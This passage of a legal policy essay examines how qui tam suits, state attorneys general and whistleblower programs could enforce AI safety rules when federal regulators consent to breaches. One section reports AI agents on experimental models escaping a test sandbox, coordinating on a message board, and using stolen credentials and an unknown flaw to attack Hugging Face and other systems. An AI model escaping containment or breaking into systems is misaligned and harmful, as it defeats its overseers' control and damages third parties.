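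The appeals court reversed her on September 1, 2026, rejecting the fourth premise. Branch (2026), in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, compared relators with a nineteenth-century surgeon who examined pension applicants for a fee. The Supreme Court had held that the surgeon was not an officer, because he worked only when an applicant appeared and drew no regular salary. A relator likewise works on one case and gets paid only for winning it. No one can inherit a relator's role the way a successor takes over an investigation when a special prosecutor resigns. The court did not decide whether relators exercise significant authority.

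It sent two other objections back to the trial court. The Constitution gives the president executive power and requires him to take care that the laws are faithfully executed. Critics argue that if suing for the United States is part of that power, Congress cannot give it to people the president did not choose and cannot fire. Judge James Ho made this point in a separate opinion in 2025, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Fifth Circuit Judge Questions Constitutionality of the FCA’s Qui Tam Provision*. WLF's *United States ex rel. Penelow v. Janssen Products* (2025), a summary of a brief from the Washington Legal Foundation, adds that relators pursue bounties rather than the public interest.

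One reply is that relators are partly suing over their own property, since under *Stevens* they own a share of the claim. Another is that the president keeps control, because the Justice Department can take over a suit or end it. This second reply is a strong defense of the present act, but it relies on the government's power to end suits, which also makes the act useless when the government has agreed not to enforce the rules. If Congress passed a qui tam law for AI without that power, relators could sue against the wishes of an administration friendly to the company, but courts would be more likely to strike the law down. Congress might reduce this conflict by letting the government dismiss a case only after it publishes its reasons and a judge hears evidence about them.

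The Supreme Court may eventually decide whether qui tam suits are constitutional. Justice Thomas wrote in *Polansky* that they occupy a "constitutional twilight zone", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Thomas Dissent Could Signal ‘Twilight’ for False Claims Act* (2023), and Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett called for the Court to consider the issue. Another appeals court heard a similar challenge in March 2026, in a $1.64 billion case against Johnson & Johnson. The judges showed "little eagerness" to abolish the suits, according to Law360's *Jessica Penelow, et al v. Janssen Products LP*. The case was still pending in September and could change the law again, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*. In Zafirov's appeal, the Justice Department sided with the relator in defending the qui tam provisions.

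### What relators have achieved

Relators filed a record 1,297 suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Justice Department, and settlements and judgments under the act exceeded $6.8 billion, also a record. That total includes awards under appeal, so the government had not collected all of it.

A relator can win a large settlement without the department's help. In 2022 the drug company Biogen agreed to pay $900 million to settle claims that it had paid doctors to prescribe its drugs. A former employee, Michael Bawduniak, had sued ten years earlier, and the department had declined to join, though it did not try to stop the case. About $844 million went to the federal government, and Bawduniak received 29.6 percent of that, or roughly $250 million.

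The best evidence on deterrence comes from the economist Jetson Leder-Luis, who studied Medicare spending after several successful suits. He compared spending on the services involved with an estimate of what Medicare would otherwise have spent. Suits that produced $1.9 billion in settlements appeared to save Medicare about $18.9 billion by changing how providers behaved. These were successful cases, so the average suit probably deters much less. Medicare also records every payment, which makes changes in billing easy to see, while nobody has a similar record of the safety tests that AI developers skip.

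The legal scholar David Freeman Engstrom examined about 4,000 qui tam suits to see who brings them and who succeeds. He found that law firms with more qui tam experience tended to get better results, which is evidence against the complaint that specialists mostly file weak suits in bulk. Suits that the department joined usually produced money, and most of the others produced none. The department may pick the best cases, or its support may make them succeed. Either way, a lawyer who gets paid only for winning has good reason to avoid a suit that the government is likely to oppose, so the executive can discourage suits without dismissing any.

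Relators also risk getting nothing when the government does act. The defense contractor KBR settled with the government for nearly $14 million in 2022, but the settlement did not cover the claims of one relator, Bud Conyers. His estate received no share of the money and no legal fees, according to Bloomberg Law's *KBR Defeats Whistleblower’s Challenge to Attorneys’ Fees Ruling* (2026).

### False statements about AI safety

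The False Claims Act already applies to AI developers that sell to the federal government. Fina and Suzor's *Federal AI Contracts and the New Era of False Claims Act Enforcement* reports that the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $356 million to $4.6 billion between fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Fina and Suzor expect most suits to concern exaggerated claims about what a model can do. These cases are hard to prove, because a model can make mistakes even when its developer is honest, the developer may not understand why it makes them, and agencies knowingly accept some inaccuracy.

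A false statement that a test took place would be much easier to prove, because the staff responsible would know whether the developer ran it. Materiality would still be hard to prove. The relator must give the government the evidence at the start, so if officials keep using the model after that, the company can argue that the false statement wasn't material. Officials might keep using it because they have few substitutes, as a military official suggested about Grok in the xAI turbine case.

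A contract would help if it made payment depend on the test and required the agency to suspend payments when the developer had not run it. Under *Escobar*, calling something a condition of payment doesn't settle whether it is material, but if the agency regularly enforced the condition, that would be good evidence that it is.

The act does not apply to the skipped test example, because the developer broke a safety rule but claimed no public money. The act also covers "reverse" false claims, in which a company hides an obligation to pay the government, so a relator might argue that the developer was concealing a fine it owed. Courts generally reject this theory when no one has yet imposed the fine. They have also been strict about fees. Bloomberg Law's *Tata Consultancy Prevails in Whistleblower's Fraud Appeal* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an appeals court rejected a claim that Tata Consultancy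 Services had avoided higher visa fees.

### State laws and California's labor penalties

About 30 states have their own false claims acts that allow qui tam suits. If a developer gave a state university a false test certificate, a relator could sue under state law, and the US Justice Department could not dismiss the case. The state attorney general often could, but in California must show good cause. California and Illinois also let relators sue over fraud against private insurers, which shows that a state can authorize these suits even when no public money is at stake.

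California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) of 2004 is a closer model for AI safety rules. An employee who suffers a labor code violation notifies the state's labor agency. If the agency does not act within about two months, the employee can sue for the penalties the state could have collected. Since a 2024 reform, the state has generally received 65 percent of the money and the affected employees 35 percent. In 2014, the California Supreme Court described PAGA suits as a type of qui tam action and rejected a claim that they violate the state constitution's separation of powers. The agency can block a suit by imposing penalties itself, but PAGA does not give it the federal government's broad power to dismiss qui tam suits.

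A qui tam law for AI safety could let a developer's employees seek the $1 million penalty under SB 53 whenever the attorney general chose not to. It would need to allow suits by employees who were not personally harmed, such as an engineer who notices a missing test.

A qui tam law for AI safety would also need protection against weak settlements. A company facing several PAGA suits over the same conduct can settle with whichever plaintiff will accept the least. In 2024 the California Supreme Court held that a driver suing Lyft had no right to intervene and object when another driver settled overlapping claims. A judge must approve each settlement and the state agency receives a copy, but if the agency doesn't get involved, the judge may hear only from the two parties that want the settlement approved.

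### Bounties paid from compulsory insurance

Some writers would extend this approach to dangerous AI research through fine-insured bounties, which draw on economist Robin Hanson's proposal for enforcing criminal law. Every developer would have to buy insurance against fines, and anyone who proved a violation would receive a bounty from the fine. Because the insurer would pay the fine, it would have a reason to check that the developer had run its tests before it sold the policy. Insurance would also make it possible to collect fines larger than the developer's wealth.

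The scheme creates new opportunities for collusion. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* describes a hypothetical bounty hunter who discovers that a laboratory is secretly training a dangerous model. The fine would be $50 million and the bounty $10 million, so the laboratory offers the hunter $15 million to stay silent. The hunter gets $5 million more than the bounty, and the laboratory saves $35 million. Any payment between $10 million and $50 million would leave both better off. If the laboratory were insured, the insurer would save the fine, so it might offer the bribe itself. Paying hunters the whole fine, as Becker and Stigler proposed, would mean that no bribe could benefit both sides.

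Under the False Claims Act, a relator who has filed a suit cannot drop it without the consent of the court and the attorney general. This stops a company from quietly buying off a relator, unless the attorney general is also willing to let the company off.

The executive could also undermine the bounties. Extinction Bounties proposes paying hunters only after a "proven conviction", to discourage false accusations. If only public prosecutors could seek a conviction, they could block a bounty by refusing to bring the case. A legislature could avoid this by letting hunters prove violations in civil court. It would also have to let them report uninsured developers, because officials who tolerate a skipped test might also tolerate a developer that never bought the insurance.

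## State attorneys general

The US Justice Department can end a relator's case, and it has tried to end the NAACP's suit against xAI. It cannot end a suit that a state attorney general brings against a developer in state court under state law. The attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and has a staff, a budget and the power to demand documents. No other outside enforcer in the United States is as well equipped to act when the federal executive has consented to a breach.

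### Why a federal promise does not bind a state

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. The governor appoints the attorney general in five others, the legislature chooses one in Maine, and the state supreme court appoints one in Tennessee. The president can fire the US attorney general but has no authority over state attorneys general.

State attorneys general can also enforce their own states' laws. Every state bans deceptive business practices, and most ban unfair ones too. In the skipped test example, the agency's letter waives only the federal duty to test. A state attorney general usually can't enforce a federal duty unless Congress has authorized it, as it did in the federal law on children's online privacy. But if the developer told customers that it tests every model for cyberattacks, the state could sue over that false claim, whatever the agency had promised. The state would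 have a weaker case against a developer that had said nothing about testing.

Attorneys general can usually subpoena documents and testimony before they sue. An advocacy group has to sue and persuade a judge not to dismiss the case before it can see any internal records. The state can subpoena the company but generally not federal officials, who can refuse a state court's demand. If the agency kept its letter secret, the state would have to get the company's copy.

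A state can also sue on behalf of its residents, under a doctrine called *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"). In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), Puerto Rico sued Virginia apple growers for turning away Puerto Rican workers. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because a state has its own interest in its residents' health and economic well-being, separate from the workers' own claims. Federal courts do not let states sue the federal government on this basis, so the developer is a better defendant than the agency.

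An attorney general enforcing a consumer law in state court often does not have to show that anyone has been hurt. That requirement would probably stop a hospital from suing in federal court over an untested model.

### When federal regulators held back

In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), twelve states and several other plaintiffs challenged the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Massachusetts argued that it was losing coastal land to rising seas. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that Massachusetts had standing to sue, saying that states deserve "special solicitude" when they sue in federal court. The Court told the EPA to reconsider and base its decision on the statute.

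The states won the case, but the EPA did not formally find that greenhouse gases endanger the public until December 2009, after a new president had taken office. It withdrew the finding in February 2026. The legal advantage may also be shrinking. Justice Gorsuch, concurring in *United States v. Texas*, suggested that lower courts should not rely on the idea of special solicitude.

New York has had more success by going after companies directly. Its Martin Act of 1921 lets the attorney general investigate securities fraud, in public or in secret, and win a civil case without proving that the defendant meant to deceive anyone. In 2001 Eliot Spitzer, then attorney general, began investigating whether Wall Street analysts were recommending bad stocks to win banking business for their firms. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had warned investors about such conflicts but had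 not yet charged any of the large firms.

Spitzer subpoenaed emails from Merrill Lynch in which analysts privately disparaged stocks they were recommending to the public. He published some of them in April 2002, and Merrill agreed to pay $100 million the next month. The SEC then joined, and in 2003 ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to separate their research from their banking. One state had prompted the federal regulator to act, which is a better result than a state penalty alone. But New York's highest court had ruled in 1987 that private parties cannot sue under the Martin Act, so the case depended on one official's willingness to bring it.

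Oregon's suit against the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase is closer to a case where the company and the government agree not to enforce the rules. The SEC sued Coinbase in 2023 for operating an unregistered exchange, then dropped the case on February 27, 2025, saying that it wanted to reform its approach to the industry and that the decision did not reflect the merits. Seven weeks later, Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, sued under the state's securities law. He said states had to fill the gap left by federal regulators who were giving up. He did not have to prove why the SEC had dropped its case. Coinbase moved the suit to federal court in June, arguing that it depended on federal law, but the SEC could not drop Oregon's claims there either.

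But a federal decision not to enforce can also lead states to drop their own cases, even though it does not bind them. In 2023, ten state securities regulators brought cases against Coinbase over a program that paid customers for locking up their cryptocurrency. By early April 2025, Vermont, South Carolina and Kentucky had dropped theirs, and Vermont cited the SEC's change of course.

### OpenAI's escaped agents

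In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. About 1,200 agents used a shared message board, and some 700 of them joined the attack. They took roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). OpenAI has said it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face reported the attack.

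California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). OpenAI had signed the White House Accord the day before, but the Accord did not protect it from the subpoena. OpenAI had also announced on September 25 that it would pause training its most capable models, and it ended the pause on October 1.

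California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing. The complaint also alleges that agents attacked foreign government databases holding health information and gained administrator access to important systems inside OpenAI.

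He also accused OpenAI of obstructing the investigation, saying it had answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The usefulness of a subpoena therefore depends on how fully the company responds, unless the attorney general is willing to ask a judge to enforce it.

### SB 53 or older law

The complaint relies on older law. Its caption cites only California's Unfair Competition Law, which dates from 1933, and a public nuisance statute from 1872. SB 53 is also missing from the claims listed by Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*. Those claims are:

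- **Deception.** OpenAI made misleading statements about safety, and its agents got into other companies' systems by impersonation and with stolen or false credentials.
- **Unfair practices.** OpenAI developed powerful models without safeguards to match the risk.
- **Public nuisance.** The break-ins interfered with other people's use of their property, and unsafe testing puts anyone with an internet-connected device at risk.

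Bonta has not brought a claim under SB 53, though he could still add one. He alleges that OpenAI failed to carry out continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for, which is the kind of breach SB 53 penalizes. But SB 53 provides only for a penalty, while the older laws let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53's duty to report a loss of control also applies only if someone is killed or injured.

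An earlier allegation shows how much SB 53 depends on Bonta's office. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it had complied. Fortune (2026) reported that Bonta's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The watchdog could do nothing more than complain about what it considered a breach.

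In his suit, Bonta asks for an injunction, the surrender of profits, repayment of money gained unfairly, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The total depends on what counts as a violation. Together, the defendants would owe $400,000 if each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each defendant, or $88 million if each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face did. Misleading statements could increase the total. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge counted hundreds of thousands of communications as separate violations.

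The injunction probably matters more to a company of OpenAI's size. A reader who replied to Vinyas doubted that the case would move fast enough to have any effect unless Bonta sought a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until the trial ends. In California, governments can get these orders more easily than private plaintiffs can. If a statute authorizes injunctions and the government shows it will probably win, judges presume that the potential harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant.

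In 2020 the state and three cities used these powers to challenge Uber and Lyft for treating drivers as contractors. The state and cities won a preliminary injunction in about three months. An appeals court suspended the order while the companies appealed, and in November voters approved a ballot measure, heavily funded by the companies, that exempted them from the law. A company with enough money may be able to get a state law changed before it has to comply with a court order enforcing it.

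OpenAI said Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. A spokesperson said the company had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The claim that the problem is common has some support. The research organization METR has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). But a company can break the law by doing what its competitors do, and the deception claim concerns what OpenAI itself told the public.

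In the Hugging Face case, the agents broke into another company's computers and that company noticed. Many AI cases would lack that advantage. If a developer skipped a test, nobody would notice in the same way, so an attorney general would need a tip, or a gap in the developer's published reports, to know what to subpoena.

### Other states against OpenAI

States had begun suing AI companies before the attack. Kentucky's suit against Character.AI was the first by any state over an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought the first state suit against OpenAI on June 1, 2026. The complaint also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and alleges that he and the company marketed ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. It has ten counts and seeks up to $10,000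 per violation, PPC Land (2026) reported. Texas has also sued OpenAI.

On June 12 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed OpenAI for a coalition of 42 states. The subpoena covered advertising and how the company keeps users engaged, among other subjects (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI said it was cooperating. In such investigations one office usually leads and the others share the evidence (The Innovation Attorney, *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*). This lets small states take part in a case they could not afford alone. But if OpenAI withholds a document from New York, all 42 states may lack it.

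After the Hugging Face attack, fifteen Republican attorneys general, including Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to OpenAI. They told it to preserve its records, protect employees who report unlawful conduct from retaliation, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show the testing was safe. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* added that the company may have broken state and federal laws. The letter does not bind OpenAI, but it puts the company on notice, which could make a later claim of ignorance less believable.

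Five of the fifteen were among the eight states that sued OpenAI on October 14. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed in their own courts. Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026) reported that the states accused OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to win users' trust, and said the chatbot then gave dangerous medical advice, reinforced delusions and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

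The states suing OpenAI borrowed their approach from cases against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). New Mexico had accused Meta of telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when it knew otherwise. A jury imposed $375 million in penalties, and in August 2026 a judge ordered $567 million more in relief. A state can use the same theory against an AI developer that has made claims about safety, even without a law about AI.

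Some of the October demands go well beyond chatbots and children. The states want courts to restrict the development of models that can improve themselves unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A judge may be reluctant to grant that under a consumer law, because there is no agreed way to show such alignment and the restriction is only loosely related to a misleading statement about ChatGPT.

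OpenAI must persuade eight judges in eight separate suits, and a win in Idaho would not bind a court in Iowa. But OpenAI is likely to argue that the First Amendment protects what ChatGPT writes, and a US Supreme Court ruling in its favor on that question could weaken all eight suits at once.

The federal executive also took some part in these disputes. The FTC began investigating OpenAI in 2023, and in September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. President Trump has also said that federal law should leave states free to protect children from AI. The suits about children therefore provide little evidence about whether a state would act against the wishes of the White House. California's suit over model testing provides better evidence.

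### Federal attempts to stop the states

Federal law can displace state law, which is called pre-emption. A president's preference that nobody enforce a rule is not a law, so it does not pre-empt state law. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court let Kansas prosecute unauthorized immigrants who had used other people's Social Security numbers to get jobs. The defendants argued that the prosecutions interfered with federal enforcement. Justice Alito answered that the Constitution gives priority to federal laws, not to the "priorities or preferences of federal officers".

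The federal executive cannot extend its consent to state law just by announcing it. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing several agencies to act against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. The order also asked for a bill that would replace many of them with a national standard.

| Federal action | Can it displace state law? |
|---|---|
| The executive order itself | No |
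| Suits by the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force | Only if a court rules that the state law is unconstitutional or conflicts with federal law |
| An FTC policy statement on state AI laws | No |
| Withholding some federal broadband money | No, but a state may weaken its law to get the money |
| An agency regulation | Only if Congress gave the agency the necessary power |
| An act of Congress | Yes |

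The task force can sue states itself or support companies that do. According to Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI asked a federal court on April 9, 2026, to block Colorado's AI Act, which is meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department then intervened on xAI's side. Its support helps xAI, but the judge still needs a legal reason to block the law. In xAI's separate suit against a California law on disclosing training data, the trial court refused to block the law and xAI appealed, according to the Open Markets Institute, which supports the law.

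A company can argue that a state's rules unconstitutionally burden business in the rest of the country, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of the pork affected. A free-speech challenge may do better against a law that dictates what a model can say or what a developer must publish, but it would be weaker against one that only requires a test.

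The order also told the FTC to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deception displaces state laws that make developers alter truthful answers. Judges do not have to follow such a statement. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a woman who had lost an arm after an injection sued the drug's manufacturer under state law. The FDA had declared that its approval of a drug's label displaced such suits. The Supreme Court gave that declaration no weight and ruled for the woman.

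Federal officials have also tried to reserve enforcement for themselves while leaving the state's law in place. In 2005 Spitzer began asking national banks whether they charged minority borrowers more for mortgages. The federal banking regulator sued to stop him, citing its own regulation, which barred states from enforcing even valid state laws against such banks. The Supreme Court rejected most of that claim in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009), ruling that states could sue the banks in court but could not use their own subpoenas to inspect them. The regulator's suit had delayed New York's investigation for four years, and by then the mortgage market had collapsed.

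Congress could stop the states more effectively. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Forty attorneys general from both parties had objected, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Congress had not passed a ban by early December 2026, and President Trump's party loses control of both chambers in January.

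The effect of a future federal bill on state enforcement would depend on its wording. A bill that displaced only laws written for AI would override SB 53 but would not affect California's suit against OpenAI, because that suit rests on laws that apply to every business. One Senate draft in 2025 would have spared general consumer laws only if they did not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI. OpenAI could have used that clause to argue that states may not use consumer laws to control how it tests models.

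A federal testing law could also narrow what states can do even without mentioning them. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected state-law claims that a company had lied to a federal agency to get a medical device approved, because policing such lies was the agency's job. A state might likewise be unable to sue a developer for falsely telling a federal agency that it had run a test. The state would have a better chance if it sued over a similar statement to customers.

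### When the attorney general also agrees

An attorney general can have the same reasons as a president to leave a company alone. Many run for governor, and national groups that support candidates for attorney general raise money from companies. In 2013 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, sued Donald Trump for fraud over Trump University, a real estate seminar program. Pam Bondi was then attorney general of Florida, where people had also complained about the program. That September Trump's foundation gave $25,000 to a political group supporting her, and Florida never sued. Bondi denied any connection, and a prosecutor who reviewed a bribery complaint found too little evidence to pursue it. Trump settled New York's case and two class actions for $25 million in 2016.

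Nobody proved why Florida held back, but New York could act without knowing the reason. Having many attorneys general helps because a company that wins over one can still face action from the others.

The opposite danger is that attorneys general will use the same power that lets them investigate a dangerous test to go after companies, or their critics, for partisan reasons. In 2023 Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, demanded records from Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported that ads on Elon Musk's platform X were appearing beside Nazi posts. In 2025 a federal appeals court found that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting and upheld an order blocking it.

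Party loyalty has not protected OpenAI so far. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October were Republicans, and they sued two weeks after a Republican president signed the Accord with the company. Bonta, a Democrat, has also investigated xAI over sexualized images that its chatbot made of real people. But harm to children is an unusually popular cause, and an attorney general who wants to be reelected has much less to gain from suing over a missing test when no one has been hurt.

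Such a suit would also need people who understand the test. The complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers from Bonta's office and relies heavily on the company's own admissions. Bonta has said he is "beefing up" his staff's AI expertise, according to The Criterion AI. New York's RAISE Act creates a specialist office, but in a department under the governor, not the attorney general. States can also hire outside experts and law firms. The firms are sometimes paid a share of the recovery, which gives them a reason to prefer a quick payment over a lasting change in how the company tests its models.

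A settlement can give a state a financial stake in the company it sued. In 1998 tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, and the payments depended on how many cigarettes the companies sold. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict in a private case. The company warned that this might bankrupt it, and dozens of states urged the court to reduce the bond because a bankruptcy would have interrupted their payments.

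A state that settles also normally can't sue again over the same conduct. Meta's August 2026 settlement, worth up to $18 billion, ended claims by nearly every state at once. If the 42 states investigating OpenAI reached a similar agreement, one negotiation could resolve claims from most of the states that might sue the company.

California and Delaware have made agreements with OpenAI. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervised its charitable assets. In December 2024 it announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control over its business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with both offices, but it still wanted to remove the limits on what investors could earn and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

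In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, stated that she did not object to OpenAI's restructuring, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. In return, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would appoint the company's directors, who must consider only the nonprofit's mission when deciding safety and security questions. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. OpenAI also promised to stay in California and to notify the attorneys general of important changes. The nonprofit kept about 26 percent of the company's shares.

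Both officials had consented to a plan they might have challenged in court. Some critics wanted Bonta to make OpenAI transfer the charity's assets to an independent organization, and he settled for less. There is no evidence of collusion, and the officials may well have thought that enforceable promises were better than years of litigation with an uncertain result. But OpenAI was also a large employer in Bonta's state, and Altman wrote afterward that he had assured Bonta the company would not threaten to leave if Bonta sued.

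The agreements did not stop the Hugging Face attack. The safety committee's clearest power is to block a release, but the escaped agents came from models that OpenAI was still testing. Bonta consented to the company's structure in 2025, then sued both the nonprofit and the company the next year. His suit shows that an official who approves a company's structure can still pursue it over later conduct.

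Other people would have had few options if California's attorney general had decided not to act. They are not parties to the 2025 agreements, and in California outsiders generally need the attorney general's permission to sue over the misuse of a charity's assets.

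## Whistleblower channels

To seek records about a skipped safety test, a state attorney general first needs a reason to suspect that the developer skipped it. The developer's employees are the most likely to supply that reason. Whistleblower laws try to get them to come forward by banning retaliation, paying for information, and naming someone to receive it. A law can do any of these without the others, so an employee may have legal protection and the promise of a reward but no one to report to who will act.

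Between 2000 and 2008, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly warned the SEC, the federal securities regulator, that the investment manager Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. Markopolos did not work for Madoff, so Madoff could not fire him. The SEC never investigated properly, and when the scheme collapsed in December 2008, customers' statements showed about $65 billion that the firm did not have. The SEC's inspector general blamed incompetence and found no evidence that improper ties to Madoff had influenced the staff.

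An agency that has consented to a breach is a worse recipient for a whistleblower's report than an incompetent one. In the skipped test example, an employee who reports the omission to the agency is telling the party that agreed to ignore it. Officials might even warn the developer that someone has reported it. If the developer later faces a fraud suit, it can also argue that the government knew the facts and kept paying.

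The earlier example of three outside enforcers who need the same internal message shows how much the recipient matters. With a one-in-five chance of a leak, the chance that at least one enforcer would win was 0.175, below the 0.25 needed to deter the developer. If better whistleblower protection raised the chance of a leak to one in two, the chance of at least one win would be 0.5 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.4375, enough to deter it. But if the employee sends the message only to the consenting agency, the outside enforcers never see it and their chance of winning does not rise.

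### The SEC program

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower program in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) sets out the terms. To qualify for an award, a person must voluntarily give the agency original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. The award is 10 to 30 percent of the money collected. The SEC pays more to people who give useful help or who first used their company's internal reporting system, and less to those who took part in the misconduct or waited too long. One whistleblower in fiscal year 2025 won an award but received nothing, because the SEC had not collected any money from the defendant.

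The SEC must generally keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, and people can report anonymously through a lawyer. Its Rule 21F-17 bars companies from impeding anyone's contact with the agency, for example with a confidentiality agreement. A company can break the rule just by imposing such an agreement, even if it silences nobody. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty.

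The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, although two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. It awarded just over $60 million to 48 people, down from $255 million the year before, according to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026). Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reported that the SEC denied all 24 claims that quarter. But by the end of September 2026 it had made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, according to Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

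Whistleblowers receive awards years after their tips, so these totals mostly reflect older decisions to enforce. The SEC (2026) filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2026, down from 583 two years earlier, so there will probably be less money for future whistleblowers.

The program pays only if the SEC brings a case and wins. A whistleblower cannot sue the company in the agency's place, as a relator can. The program also pays a share of what some other authorities recover with the same information, but only if the SEC's own action succeeds. If an employee's tip had helped Oregon sue Coinbase after the SEC dropped its own case, the employee would have received no federal award even if Oregon won.

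Protection from retaliation can also depend on reporting to the SEC. The real estate company Digital Realty fired Paul Somers, a vice president, after he told senior managers, but not the SEC, that he suspected breaches of securities law. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him, because the act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report internally or to Congress, but they must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days and cannot recover the double back pay available under Dodd-Frank.

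An employee who thinks the SEC has sided with the company still has a reason to report to it, because Dodd-Frank protects that report whether or not the agency uses it. The employee can then send the same evidence to a state attorney general and rely on state law for protection.

### Who exposes fraud, and whether rewards deter it

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent of them, the media and industry regulators 13 percent each, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. Of the employees whose names became public, 82 percent said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or changed their duties as a result.

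Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. In health care, where employees could often bring qui tam suits, they exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. But the government also pays many health care bills and keeps records of them, which may explain some of the difference. The study also covers only discovered frauds.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) tested whether the SEC's whistleblower rewards deter accounting fraud. Some companies had faced similar rewards before 2010, because state pension funds owned their shares and state false claims acts let insiders sue over fraud against those funds. Berger and Lee compared them with companies for which such rewards were new. After Dodd-Frank, the likelihood of fraud fell 12 to 22 percent in the newly exposed companies relative to the others. This is fairly good evidence, though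 it assumes the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

In *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, Grunewald (2025) called the effect of whistleblower rewards on lawbreaking understudied, but read the existing research as suggesting that they deter both accounting fraud and insider trading. All of this research concerns an agency that companies could expect to act on a good tip, so it offers little reason to think that rewards would deter a developer that the agency has already promised not to act against.

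### OpenAI's exit agreements

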